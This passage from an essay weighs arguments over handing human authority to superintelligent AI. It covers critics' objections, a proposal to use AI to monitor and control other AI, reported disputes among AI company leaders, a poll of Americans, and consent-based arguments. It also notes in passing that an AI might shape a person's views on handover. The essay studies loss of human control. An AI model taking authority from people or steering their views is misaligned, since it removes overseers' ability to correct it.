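Teslo objects partly to what people would do in such a world and partly to how it would be agreed to. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would consent. She is also unsure how anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, goes further and denies that humanity has a single will that an AI could serve. People want incompatible things, so any permanent settlement creates permanent losers. Zhou, who writes "I do not consent," thinks the losers are right to reject their own disempowerment.

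Rejecting handover is easier than saying what should happen instead. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) also opposes handover, but thinks every alternative he knows, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or too unstable to last. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes keeping humans in charge by using AI to monitor and control other AI. Mowshowitz thinks this would need a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. In *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes that if nobody has a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, it makes little sense to keep trying to build one.

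Competition helps explain why human control might be unstable. If one company waits a day for human approval and its rival's AI decides in a second, the first company will be under pressure to stop waiting. But showing that handing over control is hard to avoid doesn't show that it is good, and some people who accept the argument don't claim that it does. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that handing over control wasn't his preferred outcome, only better than everyone dying. He is like the shopkeeper who gave up her say because she couldn't have both that and fast repairs. Mowshowitz also quotes Teslo as saying that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they can't stop alone. They are much like the students who would not quit TikTok alone but would have paid for everyone to quit.

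### What AI companies say they want

In late November the dispute reached the heads of AI companies. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Their reasoning, similar to the case for self-driving cars, is that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, refusing to let it decide starts to look irrational or even unethical.

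Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly defended human control. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Axios that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

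Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving. Axios stood by its report. Mowshowitz thinks the denial matches Amodei's earlier public statements and that the Axios framing was uncharitable. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover, based on his writing and on more explicit remarks by other leaders at Anthropic.

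Amodei's distinction is sound, since a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go. It becomes harder to apply when delegated tasks add up, as in the invented town, which handed over its government one task at a time.

### What Americans told pollsters

*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a poll by Blue Rose Research that asked slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies describe as success.

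| Position | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Only 20 per cent welcomed a world without work, and 15 per cent were unsure. The largest majority opposed legal rights for AI, which are close to the political rights that Bentham's Bulldog suggests as a route to handover.

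With a sample of this size, chance alone would shift the figures by about 2 points either way. Wording probably matters more, since the share who dislike an AI-run future differs by 8 points from the share who reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI, though the ideas are nearly the same. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is hard to reconcile with the 58 per cent who would push the button. The button question may have given people who would rather slow down little chance to say so.

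The respondents were also judging from the earlier standpoint, and some may simply have preferred the world they know, so their answers don't establish that life under a benevolent AI would be bad for them. The answers are much better evidence that most Americans haven't agreed to such a life.

### Choosing for yourself and choosing for others

Unlike someone who has grown used to handover, someone who chooses it in advance judges it by values that it didn't produce, and she can still refuse it or set conditions. Elster's idea of precommitment fits her better than his idea of adaptation. Her choice deserves respect even from people who think it is a mistake.

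Someone who endorses a handover to AI in advance still might not be choosing as freely as it seems. If she believes that superintelligence is inevitable, she may be choosing the less bad of two options, and if she worked out her view by talking to an AI, the AI may have helped shape it. The population as a whole might also never choose. Bentham's Bulldog thinks power could pass to AI gradually, as it passes from one generation to the next, without a single decision to hand it over, though there would be definite steps such as giving AIs control of the legal system. In that case a few people would have endorsed the result in advance, and nearly everyone else would have grown used to it.

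A small group's consent does little to justify a change that affects everybody. Alexander's condition is that people satisfy themselves that an AI is aligned, and those best placed to do so would be a few thousand employees of AI companies. Even if they were right about the AI, everyone else would still have to agree, just as a patient has to consent to an operation even when the surgeon is right about it.

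A vote would be much better. Democracies routinely let majorities bind minorities, and this is tolerable partly because the losers can try again at the next election. A permanent handover would take that chance from the losers and eventually from the winners too.

People have argued for centuries about whether one generation can bind the next. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson wrote that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that the living inherit benefits as well as burdens from the dead, and that laws which kept expiring would cause chaos. Madison was right that people can't start from nothing every 19 years, but the US Constitution also lets each generation amend it, and Americans have done so 27 times.

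A handover contract could borrow from both men if it continued by default but required a vote every 19 years, with enough trained people to take over if the vote went against it. In the invented town, the votes would fall in years 19 and 38. By year 38 many voters would have adapted to the AI, and a critic might doubt how much their approval proved. Taking the decision away from them for that reason would be paternalistic. But the decision would still be theirs only if the town had kept enough people who knew how to run it.
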